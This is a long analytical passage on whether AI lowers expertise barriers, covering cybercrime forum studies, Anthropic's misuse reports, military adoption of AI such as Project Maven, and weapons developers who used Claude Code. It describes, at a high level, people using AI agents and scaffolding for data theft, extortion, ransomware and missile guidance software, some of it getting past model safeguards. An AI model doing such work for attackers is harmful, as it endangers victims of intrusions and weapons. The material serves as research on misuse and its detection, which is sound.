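Buyers who lack expertise are also easy to cheat. One group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. Dennis similarly worried that Libya might not have recognised defective equipment from A. Q. Khan. Criminals cannot sue a dishonest supplier, so a seller's reputation matters. New buyers may pay for several failures before they find a competent seller.

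From mid-2025, forum members increasingly worried about losing programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be that layoffs push experienced developers into crime. If that happens, AI would weaken the barrier by making experts easier to hire.

### The 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see what people ask a model to do, including people who never post on a forum. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample does not represent everyone who misused Claude, or cybercriminals in general.

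Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors, so the score is zero if any one of them is zero. They added them instead, so that someone who had built working malware would still get a substantial score if investigators knew of no victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts need attention, but a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded.

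The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more advanced work with less effort, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If a company gets better at spotting people who are already inside a victim's network, those people will make up more of its banned accounts even if criminals behave as before. The change could also look larger than it was if many accounts scored just below medium, since a small rise in their scores would move them into that category.

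Users' requests changed much less than the risk categories did. The typical account used AI for 16 attack techniques in both halves of the year. Some requests that imply the user had already broken in became 6% to 9% more common, while requests for help developing tools fell by 12%. These figures point to a real but modest shift towards live attacks.

A user's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. Unskilled users could evidently get a model to do alarming things.

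But the sample includes only accounts whose activity was enough to get them banned and documented. Beginners who gave up after an hour would mostly be missing, which makes skill look less important than it is. The rest of the score measures the help people received and the harm they might have done, not whether they could carry out a crime from start to finish.

The account with the highest score, 100, belonged to a spying operation that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It stood out for its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps to carry out. This let the model get through much of an attack without waiting for instructions. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range of techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that the ability to organise a model's work now distinguishes the most dangerous users better than technical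 skill does. That ability is a form of integration expertise, so their study suggests that skill still matters, but that the valuable kind has changed.

The new skill may not stay scarce for long. In September 2026, within a year of the spying operation's exposure, Anthropic reported that free, publicly available software reproduced much of the same scaffolding, and that several of the groups it had investigated were using such software or versions of it.

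### The cases Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one person who used an AI coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much to demand, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic says the case shows that one person with AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team, but it does not report whether any of the victims paid.

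In another case, a seller in Britain offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude. The advertisements show that someone with little skill could produce a professional-looking product, but Anthropic gives no sales figures.

The strongest evidence in the 2025 report concerns North Koreans who take remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities to earn money for their government. The regime used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help, yet kept their jobs. Keeping a job is harder than writing one convincing program, because the work continues for months and an employer can notice when it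 is bad.

Anthropic inferred this lack of ability largely from the questions the workers asked, though competent programmers also ask models simple questions. About 61% of the activity was also front-end development, or building the parts of a website or program that users see. Models have many public examples of this work to learn from, so it may be unusually easy to do without skill.

The criminal cases in the September 2026 report were larger and faster. Anthropic suspected that several of the intruders were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one operation they collected credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal, who had previously broken into hotel-booking platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased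 Claude model. A lone political activist got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises Anthropic's view that an attack's sophistication no longer shows whether a state or a lone criminal is behind it. The cases support this view better for the size and speed of attacks than for skill. ShinyHunters and the hotel intruder were experienced before these attacks, so AI may mainly have multiplied what they could already do. The activist's campaign is better evidence that one person can now replace a team, but it does not show that a beginner could.

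Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also reports that people still picked the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money. This fits the argument that logistics limits cybercrime more than coding does.

Fraudsters divide the labour in the same way. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it claimed were entirely human. AI did most of the talking: over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. But the studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, to make the apps seem genuine by holding live video calls and following users on social media. It also had to get its apps into the official stores and manage payments.

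A much smaller operator can buy part of this as a service. The 2025 report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that wrote emotionally fluent messages in several languages for romance scammers. The scammers did not have to set up a model or speak the victim's language. This kind of fraud needs little integration because the scammer only has to copy a reply into a chat.

### Why the two records disagree

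People on open forums are not a fair sample of criminals, because anyone can join, established gangs talk in private, and some capable people do not talk at all. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that a real breakthrough would have left traces, because someone would have started selling guides or tools based on it. Their argument is reasonable, since forum members quickly turned earlier techniques into products.

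The ransomware seller is a problem for that argument. According to Anthropic, the seller had been advertising on well-known criminal forums since at least January 2025, well within the period of the forum study. But the product would have looked to other members like ordinary ransomware. Hughes and colleagues searched for words such as "GPT" and "Claude", so they would have missed any advertisement that did not mention AI. Sellers often boast about AI to attract customers, but they might also hide their use of it, since experienced members mocked people who posted AI-written malicious code.

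The case also changes how to interpret beginners' preference for ready-made scripts. If AI helps someone write those scripts, beginners benefit from AI without using a model themselves. A survey of beginners' experiences with chatbots would not detect this benefit.

Differences in the tools probably matter more than differences in timing. The forum data and the 832 accounts overlap for about nine months of 2025, and the ransomware and extortion cases also fall within the forum study's period. About 80% of the banned accounts had used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, whereas most of the forum discussion was about chatbots that only gave advice. Much of the scepticism on the forums therefore applies to products from 2023 and 2024. Discussion of coding assistants was still increasing when the data ended, and Anthropic's fastest cases came later.

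Criminals with a profitable method have good reason to keep it quiet, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues also have reasons to lean towards their conclusions. Anthropic's reports advertise its ability to catch misuse and make its models look powerful, though they also embarrass the company by showing what its safeguards missed. Hughes and colleagues are open critics of the AI industry who call scenarios of AI taking over critical systems "effectively science fiction", and this may affect how they read ambiguous threads. In their favour, they reported that safeguards work better than a critic might have wanted to find.

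Neither forum posts nor company records are enough to calculate how often criminals succeed when they use AI. Forum researchers can't confirm what people did from what they say. Anthropic can see what people did with Claude, but not how many others tried and gave up, or how many committed the same crimes without AI. The evidence is broadly consistent with AI helping a small number of capable users a great deal and most people only a little. It could also fit the early stage of a wider change, in which packaged tools are about to spread practices now confined to a few groups.

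### Evidence from late 2026

A more recent study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026), sorts fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of the crime. About 86% of the AI-related content belonged to the early stages, and 62% came from a single hacking community. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the proceeds. In discussions of those two stages, people first mentioned AI 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

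Anthropic's data on hacking show a similar pattern. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop tools and other capabilities, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Such different sources are unlikely to share this pattern by chance, although Anthropic's data also show that use in live attacks is growing.

Forum members may say little about the later stages partly out of caution, because that is where they have the most to lose by talking. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* that valuable information has become rare on open forums as members have realised that outsiders collect their posts, and that much of it has moved to private spaces. They tested an AI system that joins forum conversations to draw information out of members. Over seven days, the threads it joined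 yielded on average 3.85 additional useful details about threats, compared with similar threads. Forum members evidently know things that they reveal only when someone draws them out, much like the laser builders who told visitors only what the visitors asked about. But the experiment did not study criminals' use of AI, so it does not show that they are hiding successes with it.

European agencies give a more alarming account than the forum studies. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that the agency also sees AI speeding up the exploitation of security weaknesses. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, on the criminal networks that most threaten the EU, says these networks use AI to expand their operations and reduce their risks. Police investigations can reach gangs that never appear on an open forum, so these assessments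 deserve some weight. But they are about scale and speed, and a gang that sends ten times as many fraudulent messages may still be run by the same experienced people.

Dupont has suggested ways to tell when criminals move from experimenting with AI to using it on an industrial scale. In Help Net Security, he proposes tracking the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as using AI, along with victims' reports of scams, intercepted messages and new accounts on platforms that scammers use. He accepts that advertising does not prove adoption. These measures would also reveal growth without identifying who was responsible for it. To find out whether AI is enabling beginners to carry out complex attacks, researchers would need to know whether a growing share of the people arrested for such attacks had no technical experience before they started using a model.

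## Case reports from armed forces adopting AI

An army has far more to integrate than a romance scammer does, because it has to connect a general-purpose model to sensors, weapons and classified networks, and then get thousands of people to use it properly. If a lack of integration expertise holds anyone back, it should hold back armed forces. Most published cases show them adopting AI slowly, although a lack of expertise is only one of the reasons.

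### Why armies struggle with technology they can afford

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, explains slow adoption with a theory he calls adoption capacity. According to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the theory holds that how far an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz adds that change is hardest when it disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

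Horowitz's standard example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but had the world's best battleships, so it first thought of carriers as a way to provide spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Past success can hold back terrorist groups in the same way. Al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing but the Provisional IRA never did, which Horowitz attributes to the IRA's established organisation. Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, since they cost a great deal but require little reorganisation.

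Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces could use commercial technology, and more slowly if the important uses needed purely military research. General models are commercial and cheap, so few governments will go without them for lack of money. His theory therefore implies that differences between armed forces should come mostly from how well they reorganise.

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading new technology widely than by inventing it. The United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery of the late nineteenth century, but by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as those of Britain or Germany. Ding credits a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. An army integrating AI may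 likewise need many competent people more than a few brilliant ones. However, an army, unlike an economy, can concentrate its experts on a few important systems.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, compare Germany's naval challenge to Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They conclude that weapons have become so complex that they are now harder to copy, even though information travels more easily. In an interview with The Diplomat, Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), they explained that much of the know-how is tacit and spread across so many people that neither stolen blueprints nor a kidnapped engineer would be enough. Tiny errors can also ruin a modern weapon. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than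 $20 billion on them in a decade, yet in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests and its engineers did not know why.

In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed infrastructure that most countries lacked. That forecast proved wrong. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were each making millions of drones a year. The Gillis' theory still fits stealth fighters, which have to match the best aircraft in the world, but it fits cheap drones badly because they only have to work often enough to be worth their price. Kemp found a similar difference between basic and high-performance centrifuges.

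### Eight barriers, and how many of them are know-how

The most detailed recent account of what slows AI adoption in an armed force is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Jake Steckler is a former US Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute. The paper uses drones as a case study and identifies eight barriers. It does not separate those that consist of missing know-how from the others, but its examples make it possible to do so.

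| Barrier | Example | Mainly a matter of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Research and hardware, with some know-how |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories for helicopters | Institutions |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one drone | Institutions |
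| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Institutions |
| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Industry |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned naval helicopter flew a year after the contract, but needed six more years to be ready for operations | Know-how and law |
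| Integration complexities | Units receive new systems without training or guidance on how to fight with them | Know-how |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Law and command |

Only one of the eight barriers is almost entirely a lack of know-how, and two more are partly so. A government that gave its forces all the integration expertise they wanted would still have to deal with Congress, purchasing rules, supply chains and the law of war. This counts against the idea that a shortage of skill is the main thing holding back the American military. But the number of barriers of each kind is weak evidence of how much delay each kind causes, and Steckler relies on interviews and personal experience, which cannot measure the delay.

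Know-how and institutions also affect each other. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, though to an outsider the delay would have looked like a conservative officer resisting change. Institutions also affect whether skilled people stay. Soldiers trained as AI specialists in an Army programme were promoted less often than the Army average, and the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, along with much of their knowledge.

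Part of what armed forces adopting AI lack is usable data. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz points out that a model like ChatGPT or Claude, trained on the internet, will not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that takes specialised data. The US Army has plenty of data, but in 2024 the manager of one of its AI projects described it as unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". A Navy technology chief said the fleet was keeping only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. Better general models will not solve this problem unless they can also collect and label the data.

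### Maven: from a failed trial to thousands of targets

Project Maven is the best-documented case of an armed force getting past these barriers. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because it had more drone cameras than analysts to watch the footage. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, described its first deployment in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

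The team sent its image-recognition software to Somalia, partly because a failure there would attract little attention. The software worked poorly with the older computer systems. It analyzed each frame of video separately, so the markers around objects flickered on and off, and it marked far too many things. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it.

Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work. This person worked alongside them, persuaded them to try again, and helped adjust the software to their needs. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some of the sceptics began to change their minds. But Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

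The episode is strong evidence that integration expertise matters. The analysts had the software, the computers and official backing, but they still gave up on the software until a specialist who knew their work joined them. The software was also improving, so the specialist was only part of the reason for the recovery. Manson adds that a similar deployment would be much easier today because the military now has cloud computing.

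Maven became widely useful by bringing information together. After Google left the project, the data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the project's founding chief, Drew Cukor, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Staff can choose a weapon and order a strike from the same screen, which previously required eight or nine systems.

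In Manson's book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone imagery, says that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000, the official says. The numbers come from this one person, and nobody has published a test that supports them. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If staff could process 5,000 a day, something else must have been limiting the strikes by then, such as the supply of weapons, the number of worthwhile targets or the time needed for approval.

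Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide slightly firmer evidence. Using the Maven software, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 don't include the engineers who built and maintain the software. The Pentagon is buying much of those engineers' expertise as a package. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, so mainly wealthy armed forces can afford to buy expertise this way.

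Many people with access to Maven did not use it regularly. In September 2024 an admiral at Central Command said the command had about 13,000 Maven accounts but only about 2,500 regular users (Breaking Defense, 2024). By May 2025 the system had 20,000 active users across the US military, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). CSIS estimates that there are now about 80,000, but the estimate assumes that growth continued at the rate Palantir claims.

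Claude's contribution to Maven depended on data feeds, labelled images, secure connections and a trained workforce that had taken years to build up. A force that bought the same model without these would not get the same gain. Replacing one model with another also takes skilled work. In 2026, when the Pentagon was trying to replace Claude after falling out with Anthropic, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that officials could not simply switch on other models because getting software to run on classified networks takes a lot of integration.

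Manson and Steckler both doubt that more targets led to better results. Manson says that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran by April 2026, despite the huge number of strikes. Steckler thinks that targeting is easier to automate than most military work, and that Maven has made the American way of fighting faster without changing it. If so, Maven is a useful technology but not yet a military innovation by Horowitz's standard.

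### Two programmes that fell short

Replicator missed its goal despite strong political support. The Pentagon launched the program in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to prepare for a possible war with China. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

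Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had no budget of its own, so it spent the Army's, Navy's and Air Force's money, and they made it use their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the different services chose what to buy, and some of them may have lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Steckler also blames America's weak drone industry. Units then received the drones without new guidance on how to use them.

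A lack of integration expertise more directly caused a related problem. Maven's staff had trained software to recognise Chinese ships, using a large set of images they had gathered, and wanted to run it on Replicator's drones. According to Manson, sea spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship. The software was also difficult to run on the manufacturers' drones, and the manufacturers thought their own software was good enough.

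The same bureaucracy can move quickly on a smaller project. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The company had copied Iran's Shahed, a simple drone that Russia has used in large numbers. The Gillis' argument would not rule this out, since a Shahed is far less complex than a stealth fighter. It is unclear whether such a small company could produce LUCAS in large numbers.

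The Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones lasted far longer. The idea came from Task Force ODIN, a unit that teamed drones with Apaches in Iraq in 2006. Its aviation commander recalls that the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The unit constantly experimented and upgraded its equipment, but the Army did not continue this practice when it set up permanent pairings of the aircraft in 2014.

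It chose the Shadow because it was familiar and could connect to the Apache. But the drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Apache crews were already overloaded, and the connection to the drone gave them more to troubleshoot. Infantry units had valued the Shadow for surveillance, while a former operator says aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The programme nevertheless continued until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

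The Shadow is a remotely piloted drone, so the case is about fitting new machines into a force in general, not AI in particular. It also shows that an organisation can employ people with the right expertise and get little benefit from it. Company commanders and crews soon knew that the pairing did not work, but they had no good way to tell the people who could end it, and the Army rewarded officers who reported success. Steckler's own squadron was named the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found much the same in the Soviet bioweapons programme, where fear of punishment led scientists to fake results.

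### Ukraine: cheap modules and skilled pilots

Ukraine has removed several of the barriers in Steckler's list. Testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that nobody worries about drones that fail at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach works because the drones are cheap and a human pilot controls them, so a faulty one wastes little money and seldom endangers its own side. Steckler does not think it would suit an expensive aircraft or a weapon that selects its own targets.

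A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, packages AI guidance in modules that it sells for about $300 per drone. According to a 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes are still not very precise. Electronic jamming is a major reason drones miss, and a drone that can finish its approach alone is less affected when it loses contact with its pilot.

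Ukraine nevertheless trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and wants more. Soldiers say that a new pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, and one analyst attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot. That estimate is hard to reconcile with such a large gain from a module, but both could be true if the module helps most with the last part of the flight. Engineers also spend hours making new software work with varied drones from many workshops. The module removes the need for one skill, but the army still needs people with several others.

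Even in Ukraine, which moved quickly, some senior leaders at first looked down on small racing-style drones, and later on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming. They gave in when Russia gained an advantage and troops at the front demanded the drones. Low wages and cheap Chinese parts then helped Ukraine produce them in quantity. One manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

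Several well-funded US drones performed poorly when they first arrived in Ukraine. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did better once they tested and developed their drones there, and these drones have since flown thousands of missions. Like the laser builders who had to visit a working laboratory, the companies learned things there that they could not learn at home.

### Are China's barriers different?

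China hardly faces the industrial barrier that Steckler considers hardest for the Pentagon to remove. It makes more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, and both Ukraine and the United States have struggled to do without Chinese components.

China was less well placed on know-how when scholars last measured it. Ding reported in 2024 that China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information and communication technologies, 67 places behind the United States. Only 29 Chinese universities had a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also points to regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. If a country has few people able to fit AI into factories and offices, its armed forces will probably have trouble recruiting them too.

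But these are measures of the economy and do not show how Chinese units use AI. A government that makes military AI a priority can also direct its best engineers to it. The count of universities is crude too, because it treats a university that trains thousands of AI engineers the same as one with a single published researcher. Steckler, unlike Ding, describes China as having invested in the means of spreading technology that the United States finds most difficult.

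Gilli and Gilli (2018) give another reason to expect trouble for China's more advanced systems. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, they argued that the shape of an aircraft reveals almost nothing about its sensors and software, which are harder to develop. They were replying to commentators who had concluded that China had overtaken the United States from a model of a stealth drone that it exhibited in 2018. They also argued that even an excellent drone depends on satellites, other aircraft, data links and a large skilled staff, and that such a network performs only as well as its weakest part. This seems right for a complicated operation far from home, but it has less force for large numbers of cheap drones, which China is better placed than anyone to build.

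Horowitz's theory suggests that China might also have an advantage. He found that Germany gained on Britain after 1906, when a new kind of battleship made older ones obsolete, because Germany had no large old fleet to replace. A force with fewer proud traditions in air and naval combat may find it easier to reorganise around AI. But China has been buying aircraft carriers, fighters and submarines, so it is acquiring traditional forces that may defend their position as American ones do.

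### Armed forces can use what they have not mastered

In all these cases, poor integration made AI less useful but did not always prevent its use. The analysts in Somalia could turn off software that annoyed them, but people may not notice when a system is misleading them.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little trusted it more than its record justified, an error called automation bias. People who knew more were better at judging its accuracy. Horowitz thinks the danger grows as systems improve, because people don't rely on a program that is right half the time but may stop checking one that is right nine times out of ten. An armed force that has just begun to learn about AI may therefore use it more recklessly than one that has not started.

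A shortage of expertise is therefore a poor safeguard for people under attack, because it may keep a force from using AI well while leaving it able to kill with it. Older technology has the same problem. Manson describes an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001 in which a targeting device's battery ran out and the device, when it came back on, had reset to its own position. The missile hit the Americans who had called for it.

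During the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab. Steckler says the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, reports about 120 children killed. Only Steckler's count includes teachers, which may explain part of the difference.

The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by late November.

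Until it does, nobody outside can say whether AI contributed to these deaths. If the intelligence was out of date, the failure could have happened without any AI, as similar ones did in earlier wars. But keeping a system's data current and making sure that someone acts on a warning are part of integrating it properly. A faster system gives people less time to catch such errors unless the force adds checks. Horowitz argues that AI should be compared with whatever did the job before, because human analysts make mistakes too. That comparison would need error rates for both, but the published figures on Maven are about speed.

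Governments can also make it easier to field systems before they are ready. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. The cuts remove a source of delay, but also some of the people most likely to notice that a system does not work. Steckler expects soldiers either to refuse to use such systems or to take greater risks with them.

### What war changes

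Steckler expects a war for national survival to weaken most of the eight barriers, at different speeds. Political resistance would fade first, because legislators would stop arguing over individual budget lines. Purchasing rules would loosen soon afterwards. Commanders might cling to familiar weapons, as Ukraine's did, until losses forced them to change. More money and talent would go into the technical problems, though some might still take years to solve.

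This is a forecast, and smaller wars have often not led to such changes. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds of people died because the vehicles were delayed by several years. Those wars did not threaten the United States itself. The war with Iran sped up strikes and brought LUCAS into combat, but Steckler does not think it changed how the American military as a whole is organised.

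Wartime urgency helps least with shortages of things that take a long time to produce. A government at war cannot quickly create a battery industry or a supply of rare earth minerals. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, but still rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it. It lost more B-29s to engine problems than to the enemy.

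Training skilled people also takes time, although war gives them far more practice and faster feedback than peacetime exercises do. Ukraine's drone units learn from thousands of flights a day and can find out within hours whether a change has worked. With this experience, a beginner can become a useful pilot of simple systems in a few months.

More complicated equipment takes longer to bring into use, even when a country urgently needs it. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine receive F-16 fighters, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine had crashes linked to pilot error and needed several more months before it could fly the jets consistently enough to make a difference at the front.

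## Weapons developers who used a commercial AI model

Most armed forces buy weapons from companies that employ engineers. Groups that develop their own have to find the engineers themselves, and some have recently used a commercial AI model instead. Anthropic described six weapons-related cases in its September 2026 report on misuse: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, people used Claude to develop software for weapons, and in the other two they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence.

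Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have usually uncovered such work by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can see the developers' questions during the work. Its record is therefore much fresher than the memories of retired Soviet and American weapons scientists, but it covers only the part of each project that the developers used Claude for.

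### Who they were and how far they got

| Developers | What they already had | Work they gave to Claude | Furthest stage reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell in northern Yemen | A rocket and the means to launch it | Writing guidance software | One field test, which appears to have failed |
| Freelance team in Russia | Experience of civilian and military projects, and drone electronics | Programming a drone swarm | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
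| Developer in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system in development | Specifications, a proposal and some control software | Documents for a manufacturer to approve |
| Defence researcher in China | Links to military research institutions | Programming a tool for planning attacks on air defences | Twelfth version of the software |

The cell in Yemen, the most ambitious, had three missile programmes under way, from a guided rocket to a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

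The cell test-fired the guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, and it reports no flight of either larger missile.

The Russian team set out in mid-May 2026 to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and strike without a human decision. Anthropic thinks the team was a small group of specialists with ties to a regional university, not a state body. The members claimed funding from the Defence Ministry and two other Russian sources, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. The project was at most three and a half months old when the period covered by the report ended, and Anthropic does not mention any drone flights.

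Much of the Chinese anti-torpedo project consisted of paperwork. The developer used Claude to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system that the Chinese navy might buy, and had the model criticise each draft as a hostile expert would. The system had yet to undergo certification and operational testing. The other Chinese developer produced about 16 software modules to prioritise attacks on radars and missile sites, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this person to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. It counted how often the developer mentioned particular weapons, but warned that the counts reflect the developer's interests rather than the software's capabilities.

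In the two supporting cases, Claude did office work. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to automate price searches and tender documents. A Chinese defence writer who led a team of three used it to research a foreign weapons programme and draft briefings for senior officials.

### Missing know-how or cheaper labour?

Anthropic observes that the people in the four development cases already knew the weapons hardware and firmware they were programming for, and could get hold of it. They were unlike the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial. The model might therefore have supplied know-how they lacked, or only done work they could have done themselves or paid someone to do. Telling which would require comparing what each group achieved with what it could have achieved without the model, given more time and money. Nobody has that comparison, but the circumstances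 of each case give some indication.

The AI model probably saved the Chinese developers work that they could have done without it. A researcher with links to military academies has colleagues who can program and criticise a draft, and Anthropic says the model mainly saved time in the anti-torpedo case. The Russian team is harder to classify. Its members were evidently capable of professional technical work, but a drone swarm requires several specialities, and a small team is unlikely to have been strong in all of them.

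The cell in Yemen is the case where the developers most likely lacked know-how. In *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Akash Shah argues that the cell used Claude to get around a shortage of qualified engineers that has long held back non-state groups. Shah calls it the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of such a group replacing an engineering team with a commercial AI agent to improve ballistic missiles. He considers the Russian freelancers a second, independent example and takes this as a sign that more groups will follow.

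Anthropic supports part of this when it says that Claude took the place of software engineers, but it doesn't say whether the cell had tried and failed to find any. The Russian team is also a weak second example, because people who program for a living may only have wanted to work faster.

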